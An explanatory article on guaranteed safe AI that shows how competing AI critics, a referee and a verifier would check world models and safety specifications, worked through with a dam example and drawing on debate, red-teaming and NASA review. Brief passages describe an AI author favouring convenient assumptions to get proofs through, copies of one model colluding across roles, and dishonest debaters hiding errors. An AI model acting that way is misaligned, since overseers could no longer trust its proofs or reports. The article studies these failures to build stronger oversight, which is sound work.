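# Adversarial critique of world models and safety specifications by competing AI systems

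## What is being criticised, and why does safety depend on it?

Adversarial critique of world models and safety specifications is a proposed check on mathematical proofs that an AI system is safe. Any such proof depends on two documents being correct. One is the world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The other is the safety specification, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in the world model's terms. If either is flawed, the system can be dangerous even though the proof is valid. Under the proposal, other AI systems, called critics, search both documents for flaws and earn a reward for what they find. A referee, which can be a person, a program or a procedure, decides which reported flaws are real.

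These proofs come from guaranteed safe AI, a line of research that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, named and set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They note that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass rigorous safety certification, and argue that developers of sufficiently capable AI systems should likewise have to show that their systems are safe. They also argue that testing alone cannot show this. For instance, users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation.

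### Three components and a conditional guarantee

The framework's third component, alongside the world model and the specification, is the verifier. The AI system proposes an action, a plan or a control program, and the verifier uses the world model to look for a proof that the proposal meets the specification. Instead of an all-or-nothing proof, the verifier can establish a sound upper limit on the probability that the proposal breaks the specification. Only approved proposals take effect. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish eleven grades of verifier. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and only the top three grades give what they consider strong guarantees.

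Proving safety requires a world model because safety concerns outcomes. A verifier can prove from a gate controller's program alone that the controller sends the command "open" whenever a sensor reading passes a certain value. To prove that the water level then falls, it also needs a description of the gates, rivers and reservoirs.

The verifier proves that every course of events allowed by the world model *M*, with the controller *C* in charge, satisfies the specification *S*. This is a statement about *M*. For it to show that the system is safe in the real world, real events must be among those *M* allows, and *S* must capture what people mean by safe. No proof checker can settle either condition. The proof itself is easier to trust, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it, however long the search for it took.

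Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining each document by how much safety each way would provide if it succeeded. The two rankings are independent, so entries in the same row do not correspond to each other.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges rate safety by intuition |
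| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have audited in full | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law | Formal logic, with neural networks tying human concepts to physical states |
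| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI systems write and humans audit |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts |

The ends of both scales are mostly of theoretical interest, because few useful properties hold in every possible world and nobody has a complete formal account of what humans want. A system can also mix levels, with a strong model of its own sensors and a much weaker one of the people around it.

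### A dam gate

Dalrymple and colleagues hope to secure critical infrastructure, including dams, in this way, and an invented dam shows how the components fit together. An AI controller reads the water level once an hour and sets the gate for the next hour. In the world model, the river brings in at most 500 cubic metres of water a second, the fully open gate releases 600, and the level changes only through the difference between inflow and release. The reservoir's surface in the model covers 10 square kilometres near the top, so 100,000 cubic metres of water raise the level by one centimetre.

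The specification is that the level never exceeds 50 metres. The controller opens the gate fully whenever the reading is 49 metres or more, and the level starts below 49 metres.

The proof has two cases. If an hour begins with the level below 49 metres, at worst the gate is shut and the river runs at its maximum throughout. This adds 1.8 million cubic metres, or 18 centimetres, so the level stays below 49.18 metres. If an hour begins with the level between 49 and 49.18 metres, the gate is fully open and the reservoir loses at least 100 cubic metres a second, so the level falls by at least 3.6 centimetres over the hour. In both cases the level stays at or below 49.18 metres, so it never reaches 50.

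The argument is correct and covers every pattern of inflow the model allows, including patterns no tester would think to try. But the two documents it relies on contain flaws, which the critics are meant to find.

### Models that allow more than can happen

The dam model allows any sequence of inflows, each up to 500, without forecasting the river or assigning probabilities, and the proof has to work for every sequence. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for parts of the world that are hard to predict, especially human behaviour. The model specifies a set of things a person might do, and the verifier checks the specification against each of them.

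A model built in this spirit can be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen, and perhaps more. Let *R*(*s*) be the set of states that the world can actually reach in one step from state *s*, and *M*(*s*) the set that the model allows. The model is a sound over-approximation if *R*(*s*) is contained in *M*(*s*) for every *s*. Applying this at each step shows that every real history is also a history in the model, so whatever the verifier proves about all the model's histories is true of the real one. The paper's definition applies the same idea more generally, covering probabilistic dynamics and models that describe the world only coarsely.

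A model that allows too little can therefore make the system unsafe, while one that allows too much makes it less useful. Suppose a cautious author raises the limit on inflow from 500 to 700 cubic metres a second. The new model is more certain to include the real river's behaviour, but the proof no longer holds. With the gate fully open, the reservoir may now gain 100 cubic metres a second, and from 49 metres it passes 50 in about 28 hours. No rule for the gate can prevent this if the flood lasts long enough. The engineers would have to build a bigger gate, accept a weaker specification or find grounds for a lower limit.

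In open-ended settings, conservatism can make a system unusable. A participant in an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* objected that it helps little where the model cannot predict well. If a world model for software could not tell safe code from code with an undiscovered security hole, it would have to treat all code as dangerous, and nobody could run any. The objection is sound as far as it goes. Over-approximation makes an author's task much easier, because it requires only a limit for the river and not a forecast, but somebody still has to know that limit, and it has to be low enough to be useful.

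### What a small chance of error adds up to

An author will rarely be certain that a model is sound. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this doubt in the conclusion. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each of *n* steps, and the verifier has proved that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) satisfies the specification relative to the model. Then the policy satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This is because the proof applies if the model is right at every step, and the chance of the model being right is at least 1 − *e* for the first step, (1 − *e*)<sup>2</sup> for the first two steps together, and so on.

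The dam controller takes 24 steps a day and 8,760 a year. If *e* is one in ten thousand, the guarantee is 99.8 per cent for a single day but 42 per cent for a year. If *e* is one in a million, the guarantee is 99.1 per cent for a year but only about 65 per cent for fifty years, a modest working life for a dam. To promise 99 per cent for one year, the author has to keep *e* to a little over one in a million.

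These figures are lower limits, because the model can be wrong in some hour without causing harm. But the multiplication is valid only if *e* limits the chance of error in each hour given that the model has been right so far. If *e* limits only the overall chance of error in each hour, the best available guarantee is 1 − *ne*, because errors in different hours may depend on one another. The yearly figure when *e* is one in ten thousand then drops from 42 to 12 per cent.

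Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before each renewal, with a monitor that checks for signs that the model is inaccurate and a trustworthy backup that can take over. Shortening the deployments does not by itself improve the overall guarantee, because 365 daily guarantees of 99.8 per cent multiply to the same 42 per cent as before. Any improvement comes from problems caught by the monitor or by the repeated verification.

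The formula still has two gaps that matter for critique. It gives no method for finding *e*, so someone has to supply the value from evidence about the model. It also covers only the world model. If the specification permits some harm, the policy can satisfy it perfectly while that harm occurs, whatever the value of *e*.

### Why AI systems write the documents, and where trust then gathers

Engineers have long written world models by hand for subjects such as aircraft controllers, self-driving cars and epidemics, and Dalrymple and colleagues think this gives the best understanding of a model's assumptions. They doubt that it can work for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. One of their alternatives is to have large language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, whose steps can include chance. AI then does most of the work.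 The result counts as level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly someone audits it.

The largest public attempt to build tools for this work is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million. The programme has changed course since its launch in 2024. It first aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. It also planned to fund specialised AI systems that could use its tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the director at the time and first author of the framework paper, explained that this part had stopped because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected,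 most of the needed abilities would soon arrive by default, and the selection would more likely than not have ended with no successful team.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, had taken over from Dalrymple by the end of April 2026 (ARIA, 2026). Her revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), records that £18 million moved from specialised AI to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also gives a second reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, and ARIA's 2026 call for proposals included one track for building verified components and another for adversarial evaluation.

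The programme still expects AI to do the drafting. Ammann observes that AI agents produce software far faster than people can verify it. He cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The tools are meant for fleets of such agents, which would write models, specifications and proofs together with human experts.

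As this work grows, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The trust base is whatever people have to accept without proof. Nobody needs to trust the AI system that found a proof, because a small, well-understood program can check the proof line by line, but no such program exists for the claim that a river stays below 500 cubic metres a second. As machines become able to check more of the other work, a larger share of the remaining risk lies in the model and the specification.

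The author's incentives make this worse. The dam proof succeeds with a limit of 500 and fails with 700, so an AI author rewarded for finished proofs has a reason to prefer 500 regardless of how the river behaves. The AI need not intend to deceive, since training that rewards finished proofs would by itself favour convenient assumptions.

Human audit is the obvious remedy, and both the level 3 world model and the level 5 specification require it, but auditing is slower than drafting. Dalrymple and colleagues briefly suggest that AI systems could help the auditors by serving "to critique proposed specifications" and by generating "examples of cases where two candidate specifications differ". At the dam, for example, one candidate specification might limit the water level at every moment and another might limit its daily average. A critic would look for a day on which the level passes 50 metres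 for an hour while the average stays below 50, and a human could then say which specification's verdict was intended.

The remark concerns specifications only, and the paper does not develop it into a procedure. Ammann goes further and wants tools that help human auditors check assumptions as well as specifications by pointing out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The thesis leaves open how far people can rely on AI for this work, but it holds that AI agents should be useful here without anyone having to trust them blindly.

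### The objection that good models are out of reach

Some critics of the framework think that checking the documents is beside the point, because nobody can write adequate ones for the problems that matter most. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues this in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds says that with a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on asking directly what could go wrong and why. The talk's main example is a proposal from an earlier paper by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require DNA synthesis machines to prove their products safe for humans. Biologists do not know what much of human genetic material does,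 so Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the proof would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Andrew Dickson made a similar argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, and the existing successes of formal verification are narrower than they look. Engineers used it on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and verifying software does not address the rest. Dickson thinks there is no hope in the near term of precisely modelling threats that involve human bodies or minds. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. Even a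 perfect model would need data about its starting conditions that nobody can collect.

Ammann has answered both critics. The main reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect people would not require simulating a body for years. It would be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can work with any protein on the surface of human cells to let the virus in. Such a test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is the usual drawback of over-approximation. Ammann says the approach suits domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. Any approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, but in this one they are at least written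 down where others can attack them.

In the DNA example, the two sides are partly discussing different proposals. The framework paper's modest proposal is a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, and most of Dickson's argument does not apply to it. The paper also proposes a more ambitious system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. That system needs a model of how molecules cause disease, and Dickson's doubts apply to it in full.

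Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that sufficiently accurate world models are impossible. They argue that such models must be possible, because an AI system that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would itself need an accurate picture of the world. But nobody can audit a picture buried in the weights of a neural network, so the argument doesn't show that a model can be both accurate and auditable. They concede in the same paper that for human behaviour there may be a basic trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility.

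Dickson's forecast that AI would bring major help only once it reached superintelligence has held up less well, judging by the reasons ARIA gave for changing course. But Dickson accepted that AI would help prove theorems, and placed the real difficulty in modelling and specification, where faster proofs are of little use. The current state of the field fits that division. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, includes quantitative verification among the methods worth pursuing, but concludes that present methods cannot support strong assurances about how the most advanced systems will behave.

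The critics have the stronger argument for open domains, and Ammann largely concedes this. The concession weakens the framework because its case for urgency rests on very general and capable systems, which are the hardest to confine to well-understood domains. For dams, grids and firewalls, the dispute is over whether moving the problem into an explicit world model and safety specification makes it easier to solve. It does if someone can find flaws in the model and specification more reliably than in the AI system's behaviour.

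## How does critique by competing AI systems work, step by step?

Critique proceeds in rounds. An author submits a world model and a safety specification, critics search them for flaws, a referee rules on the critics' reports, the author makes repairs, and the verifier runs the proof again. No standard procedure exists, so the version here combines the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues with older methods from program verification and two proposals for organising AI systems, debate and the open agency model.

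### One round, and who sees what

The author submits the world model, the specification, the proof, and a list of the proof's assumptions, with the grounds for each. For the dam, the list would include the inflow limit of 500 cubic metres a second, supported by, say, thirty years of readings from a river gauge. The author may not change the documents during the review.

Each critic receives the whole submission, a set of data, and tools such as a simulator that runs the model. The data and tools need to be recorded because a lack of objections from a critic is weak evidence about anything the critic could not examine. For example, critics without the gate's operating log are unlikely to discover that the gate is slow. Some of the data should be new to the author, who could otherwise have fitted the model to the readings the critics use to test it.

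The critics work separately and file their reports without seeing one another's. In each report, the critic identifies the faulty part of a document, explains what can go wrong, and attaches a witness, which is evidence that takes far less work for the referee to check than it took the critic to find. The referee decides whether the flaw is real and how serious it is, preferably without knowing who filed the report, and critics earn rewards only for reports the referee upholds. The author then sees the upheld reports and repairs the model, the specification or the controller. The verifier has to run the whole proof again, because a change to one assumption can undermine any step that relied on it.

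The roles are separate because their interests conflict. An author who also ruled on flaws could dismiss any that undermined the proof, and a critic who ruled on its own reports could uphold them all.

In 2023, Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, made a general case for this division of labour, which he called the open agency model. In an open agency, generative models produce many different proposals, varied critics help people choose among them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps with fixed budgets and schedules. Drexler contrasts this with a single AI system that both plans and acts, and whose plans others may be unable to interpret. When different systems plan and check, the planner has to put its plan in a form the others can read, and they can reject a plan that it explains badly. Dalrymple and colleagues credit Drexler with separating specification,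 problem-solving and solution-checking in this way.

Drexler's model describes roles without specifying which systems fill them, so one very capable AI model could in principle fill them all. That makes an open agency easier to build, but copies of one AI model may share blind spots or collude, even when they are assigned different roles.

### Five kinds of flaw

Flaws differ in what a witness looks like and how much work the referee has to do. The dam example from the previous section starts with four flaws, and a careless repair can add a fifth.

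| Kind of flaw | At the dam | Witness | What the referee must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction on real data | The gate takes two hours to open, but the model treats it as instant | A logged opening after which the level rose, where the model predicts a fall | Run the model on the logged conditions and compare |
| Unrealistic assumption | An emergency release from a dam upstream can raise the inflow to 700, past the limit of 500 | The upstream dam's operating manual | Judge whether such a release could happen |
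| Omitted variable | Debris reduces how much water the gate releases | Inspection reports of a blocked gate, with a calculation of the effect | Confirm that blockages occur and are large enough to matter |
| Harm that the specification permits | A sudden full opening floods a village downstream | A run of the model in which the release jumps from 0 to 600 while the level stays below 50 metres | Confirm the run by program, then ask people whether the outcome is acceptable |
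| Internal contradiction | Two lines of a revised model disagree about what an open gate does | The two lines, and a situation to which both apply | Run an automatic logic check |

The slow gate is easy for the referee to judge. Suppose the log records the gate opening while the river was bringing in 480 cubic metres a second. The model predicts that the level falls by 4.3 centimetres over the next hour, but the gauge shows a rise of about 12 centimetres because the gate was still moving. Unless a sensor was faulty, the model is wrong. The flaw is mild, though, because even if the gate released nothing until it was fully open, two hours at the maximum inflow would add 36 centimetres to the proof's 49.18 metres, and the level would still peak at 49.54 metres.

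The limit on inflow may fit all the past data. The river may have stayed below 500 for all thirty years because the upstream dam never had an emergency. The critic's evidence is about something that could happen, so the referee needs an engineer's judgement as well as a program.

Debris is more dangerous than the slow gate. The open gate releases only 100 cubic metres a second more than the river brings in, so the water level rises if debris blocks more than a sixth of the gate's capacity. If debris blocks a quarter, the gate releases 450 cubic metres a second against an inflow of 500, and the level rises 1.8 centimetres an hour. Starting from 49.18 metres, it passes 50 metres in about 46 hours.

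The village flood reveals a different sort of gap, this time in the specification. The village can flood even if the model is perfectly accurate about the reservoir, because the specification covers nothing below the dam. A two-hour opening makes the wave smaller, but the specification would permit the flood either way.

The contradiction could arise if the author responds to the upstream dam by raising the inflow limit to 700 but keeps an old assumption that the level always falls when the gate is fully open. With an inflow of 700 and a release of 600, the level must rise according to the water balance but fall according to the old assumption. No course of events can satisfy both, so the model silently excludes the floods that the author meant to add. The verifier checks only what the model allows, so it would approve the dam.

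Contradictions are the easiest flaws to check for, but their absence is weak evidence that a model is right. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, turn plain descriptions of situations into formal models. The researchers had written reference models for nine games. A strict audit of internal consistency checked, for example, whether probabilities added up to one. Of the 135 generated game models, 134 passed the audit, but only 28 exactly matched the reference.

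In the games, the language models mostly added structure that the reference lacked. For example, Claude Opus 5 invented bid amounts in a game whose instructions ruled them out. In more open-ended situations, four of the five language models mostly omitted expected structure. The figure of 28 is a harsh measure, because two reasonable models of the same game can divide it into states differently, and the comparison counts that as an error. But an automatic checklist of required and forbidden content passed all 135 game models, including the one with the invented bids. The errors that matter most to a safety proof can pass both simple checks.

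### Repairing the dam

Suppose the referee upholds the four original reports. The author learns that the upstream reservoir can store at most 5 million cubic metres. Its releases can therefore push the total inflow over any period above the old limit by at most that amount, which would raise the lower reservoir by 50 centimetres. The engineers install a screen that keeps the gate's capacity at 550 cubic metres a second or more. To protect the village, the specification gains a rule that the release may rise by at most 100 cubic metres a second each hour, and the controller now opens the gate in hourly steps of that size. The gate completes each step in well under an hour, but the new model includes a full hour's delay to be cautious.

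The new proof starts from the last hourly reading below the level at which the controller begins to open the gate. In the worst case, the gate is shut and the river is flowing at 500 cubic metres per second. The model counts no release for two hours, because the controller has not reacted in the first and its first step does not yet count in the second. Over the next five hours the model counts releases of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 cubic metres per second, and after that 550, which is enough to lower the level. Over those seven hours the reservoir gains 7.2 million cubic metres, which raises it by 72 centimetres, and the upstream dam can add another 50 centimetres.

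The total rise is 1.22 metres. If the controller starts opening the gate at 49 metres, as before, the level can reach 50.22 metres and the proof fails. The proof succeeds if the controller starts at 48.5 metres, because the level then peaks at 49.72 metres.

The critics can attack the new assumptions in the repaired documents. The screen might clog, the upstream operator might enlarge its reservoir, and a rise of 100 an hour might still be too fast for the village.

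### The older loop, and where it stops

Computer scientists automated a narrower version of this process long ago, in a method called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. As *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes it, a program called the learner finds a candidate that meets the specification on a limited set of inputs, and a verifier checks the candidate on all possible inputs. If the verifier finds an input on which the candidate fails, it adds that input to the learner's set and the loop repeats. According to *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), the method began as a way to complete partly written programs so that they matched a reference program.

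*Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020) gives a small example. The task is to find a function *g* for which *g*(*x*) + 1 is positive for every real number *x*. The learner proposes *g*(*x*) = *x*. The verifier can refute this with, for instance, *x* = −2, where the sum is −1. The learner uses this counterexample to propose *g*(*x*) = *x*<sup>2</sup>, for which no counterexample exists.

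The loop ends with a guarantee only if the verifier can prove that no counterexample exists. Some versions use a searcher that can find counterexamples but cannot prove a candidate correct. Critics of a world model have the same limit, so the model may still be wrong even if they find nothing.

A related method repairs models instead of candidate programs. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) starts from a simplified model of a program, because checking the full program would take too long. In the version that Kroening, Groce and Clarke describe, the simplified model is built as a sound over-approximation, which means it allows everything the program can do and possibly more. It may therefore produce a spurious counterexample, a failure that the real program could never reach. The method tests each counterexample against the program and, if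 it is spurious, adds enough detail to the model to rule it out.

For the original dam, a simplified model might track the water level but ignore the gate. It would allow the level to rise from 49.9 metres to above 50 in an hour, as if the gate were shut. In the detailed model, the controller always has the gate open at that height, so the counterexample is spurious, and the method adds the gate's position to the simplified model.

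Both loops rely on the correctness of something formal, either a specification or a detailed program. If the detailed dam model has the gate opening instantly, refinement will not reveal the two-hour delay. Refinement removes impossible events from a model that allows too much, while most of the critics' work at the dam is to find things that can happen but that the model doesn't allow, such as the slow gate, the debris and the upstream dam. Somebody has to bring in evidence from outside the model to find those.

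*Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses language-model agents to build and test a world model. One agent gathers background knowledge from the web, another writes an executable world model, and two more test it. One tester writes small automatic tests of the model's rules, and the other tries to carry out tasks inside the model, looking for faults such as goals that no sequence of actions can reach. The agent that wrote the model repairs the faults they find, for two or three rounds.

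The testers made a large difference. On a benchmark of 18 simulated control tasks, the full system predicted the next state with an accuracy of 0.92 on tasks with discrete actions. Without the tester that wrote automatic tests, accuracy fell by 0.30. The final model beat the first draft on 69 per cent of these tasks and was never worse. On another benchmark, however, the repairs improved 14 per cent of the models and damaged 7 per cent, which is a good reason to check everything again after each repair.

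Over the rounds, errors of form such as mismatched data formats disappeared, and most of the remaining errors concerned how the simulated world behaves. With continuous actions, even the full system scored only 0.36. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, which is far behind current models, so the scores matter less than the change in the kind of errors. The testers worked mainly from the same written description as the author, one language model played all the roles, and no independent referee judged the reports. A mistake in the description could therefore go undetected in every round.

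### Debate, for evidence that is open to dispute

If a critic cites the upstream dam's manual, the author could reply that the operator's licence forbids large releases in wet weather, and the critic could answer that the licence makes an exception for emergencies. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to settle such exchanges. Two AI systems receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and the systems learn by playing against each other.

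The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best strategy, and a judge can reach sound verdicts on questions too hard for the judge to answer alone.

Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from the theory of computation. If the judge can carry out only quick checks, a single system can convince it of any claim that has a short proof it can check. Problems of this kind form the class NP. When a second system argues against the first, the judge can also decide claims of the form "there is a statement *x* that survives every reply *y*", and each further turn allows one more level of reply. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, a debate in which both sides play perfectly can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with modest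 memory but possibly enormous time. The debate stays short because the two sides pursue only one disputed point at each turn.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. In the debates, an honest player and a lying player committed to different digits, then took turns choosing pixels to reveal. The honest player won 88.9 per cent of the games. The players could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. A debate about the dam likewise needs logs and manuals that neither side can forge.

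Later work has tried to make debate more practical. The original theory assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which a polynomial number is enough. Experiments have produced mixed results on how much debate helps judges, although *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a gain. A dishonest debater may also be able to hide an error inside a long argument.

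### Showing a flaw and winning an argument

Unlike a debater, who has to persuade a judge, a critic has to show a flaw. That makes critique the safer basis for a ruling on the slow gate, because a program can compare the prediction with the log and the critic's eloquence makes no difference. A judge is easier to mislead, and Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. An engineer who has trusted the 500 limit for decades may be hard to convince, however good the evidence is.

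But while a critic's witness can prove that a model has a flaw, no comparably short piece of evidence can prove that it has none. If the author wins a debate, the result supports the model only to the extent that the opponent was able to find its flaws. If the opposing system did not know about the upstream dam, the author would win even though its limit was false.

In the debate game, refuting one of an opponent's arguments is enough to win, however many others still stand. The same rule applies to safety proofs, because a proof fails if any assumption it needs is false. Irving and colleagues warn that human judges may find this rule unnatural and give credit for the arguments that survive, so a referee would need explicit instructions to apply it.

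A sensible review would use checkable witnesses where possible and keep debate for the remaining disputes. The argument over the upstream dam might then narrow to one clause of a licence, which the referee can read. The question about the village is harder, because debaters can establish how high the water would rise in its streets, but people must decide how much flooding is acceptable.

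## How does this relate to red-teaming and independent review in safety engineering?

Engineers and armed forces appointed people to find fault with their work long before AI systems could do it. Armies and security firms use red teams, NASA has a separate organisation to check its most important software, and safety assessors write down reasons why an argument for safety might fail. AI critics would do a mixture of these jobs and face some of the same difficulties over who may see what, who pays, and who has to act on a finding.

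### Red teams

A red team is a group assigned to attack a system or plan to expose its weaknesses. The name comes from war games held during the Cold War, in which red stood for the Soviet side. In computer security, red teams try to break into an organisation's systems as a real intruder would. Other red teams attack reasoning. The CIA set up its Red Cell just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to write analyses that challenged the agency's usual assumptions. A critic of a world model is more like the Red Cell than an intruder, because it challenges a set of beliefs about the world.

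A red team can win without changing anything. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American war game, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing force and sank 16 simulated warships in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what the opposing force could do from then on. They argued that stopping so early would have wasted a long and expensive exercise. Van Riper gave up his command and complained that the rest was scripted. The organisers acted as both author and referee, a combination that separate roles are supposed to prevent.

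### Verified software under attack

The closest precedent for attacking a system that comes with proofs is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran in the 2010s. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes the programme's work on two aircraft, a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself. *DARPA's HACMS Program*, by Fisher, explains that researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and engineers who knew the helicopter then applied the tools to it.

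The engineers modeled how the software's components fit together and wrote a contract for each component stating its assumptions and guarantees. They then used a program to try to prove that the contracts together gave the system the required properties. The mission computer, which communicates with the ground, ran on seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof that it keeps components apart unless the design connects them. The engineers also rewrote critical code in a language that rules out common memory errors.

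A red team of professional penetration testers attacked both aircraft before this work began. It easily took over the quadcopter in several ways and broke into the helicopter's original software within an hour. The developers then gave the team all their design documents, models, analysis results, source code and compiled programs. After each of three phases, the team attacked the parts that the engineers had rebuilt. At first it attacked remotely, and later it could also start from non-critical software already on board. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the quadcopter carried an untrusted copy of the Linux operating system for the team to attack in one demonstration.

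The team found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. The developers also staged attacks in flight, with a safety pilot aboard the helicopter. In one, they used an infected USB device to try to spread a virus from the data logger and disable the camera. In another, they used sabotaged camera software to try to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed against the final software. The camera was a realistic entry point, since hackers had hijacked a conventional quadcopter through its camera by overwriting the encryption keys, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

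Skilled attackers with full information looked for memory errors, arithmetic faults and breaches of isolation in the verified components and found none, which is good evidence that the proofs described the real machines. But the helicopter's flight computer ran an unverified commercial operating system, which the engineers accepted because the verified mission computer stood between it and the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified.

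The result is much weaker evidence about the assumptions behind the security requirements. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may issue any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. They therefore required the aircraft to execute only well-formed commands from the ground station. An attacker who stole an authorised user's identity could crash the helicopter without violating this requirement, and the developers accepted that this had no easy fix. They also assumed that an attacker could always jam the radio, so they promised timely execution of authorised commands only when nobody was jamming it.

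*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) discusses the first of these gaps, noting that HACMS did not consider seemingly harmless commands that lead to failures. A critic of the specification would have started by looking for legitimate commands that crash the aircraft and asking whether the aircraft should refuse any of them. The developers had a reason to say no, since they thought it was a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military aircraft. Failed hacking attempts cannot show whether this decision about what counts as acceptable was right.

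### Attacking a system and attacking a description

At the dam, a red team might forge a water-level reading and watch the gate open. Nobody could then argue that such a failure is impossible. A real system also includes everything its model leaves out, so the team could learn that the gate takes two hours to open just by opening it, even if they had never suspected that the model was wrong about this.

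A critic of the world model has only the model's description, so it needs the operating log to show that the gate is slow. The referee then has to judge the log as well as the flaw.

On the other hand, a red team can attack only systems that already exist and that their owners are willing to see break. Nobody will send 700 cubic metres of water a second into a full reservoir to test a dam, but a critic can examine that flood on paper before anyone builds the dam. The two methods also complement each other, because each real failure a red team produces is a concrete case that a critic can use against the model.

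### NASA's independent reviewers

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) brings in people from outside a project to check its software throughout development. NASA's *IV&V Overview* distinguishes verification ("Are we building the product right?") from validation ("Are we building the right product?"). At the dam, verification would establish that the controller keeps the water below 50 metres, while validation would examine whether 50 metres is the right limit and whether the specification should protect the village. A formal proof does much of the verification but almost none of the validation, so critics of a model and specification are mostly doing validation.

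NASA requires its software reviewers to be independent in three ways. They use their own expertise to assess the software. An organisation separate from the developers manages them and chooses which parts to examine, with what methods and on what schedule. Their budget comes from outside the development organisation, although projects may pay for services directly. Whitman, Amoroso and colleagues write in *IV&V Assurance Case Design for Artemis II* that the review programme reports to NASA's safety office.

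Independent review is too expensive to use everywhere. NASA's software engineering requirement SWE-141 makes it compulsory for the agency's top category of projects, for some in the next category depending on payload risk class, and for any others that a senior official selects. Cheap AI critics could extend review to projects that now go without. There is some reason to think outsiders would find problems in those projects. NASA reports that new tools and perspectives kept turning up problems in the Space Shuttle and International Space Station well into operations, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on both. These problems could have had severe consequences, including for the crew.

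Assumptions get less systematic treatment than code. *Assumption Management in Complex Human Spaceflight* argues that NASA should make managing assumptions a formal safety discipline in Artemis, its campaign to return people to the Moon. In Artemis, government agencies, companies and foreign partners all depend on capabilities that others are still developing. The list of assumptions that an author submits for critique, with the grounds for each, would be a small version of this practice.

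### Defeaters

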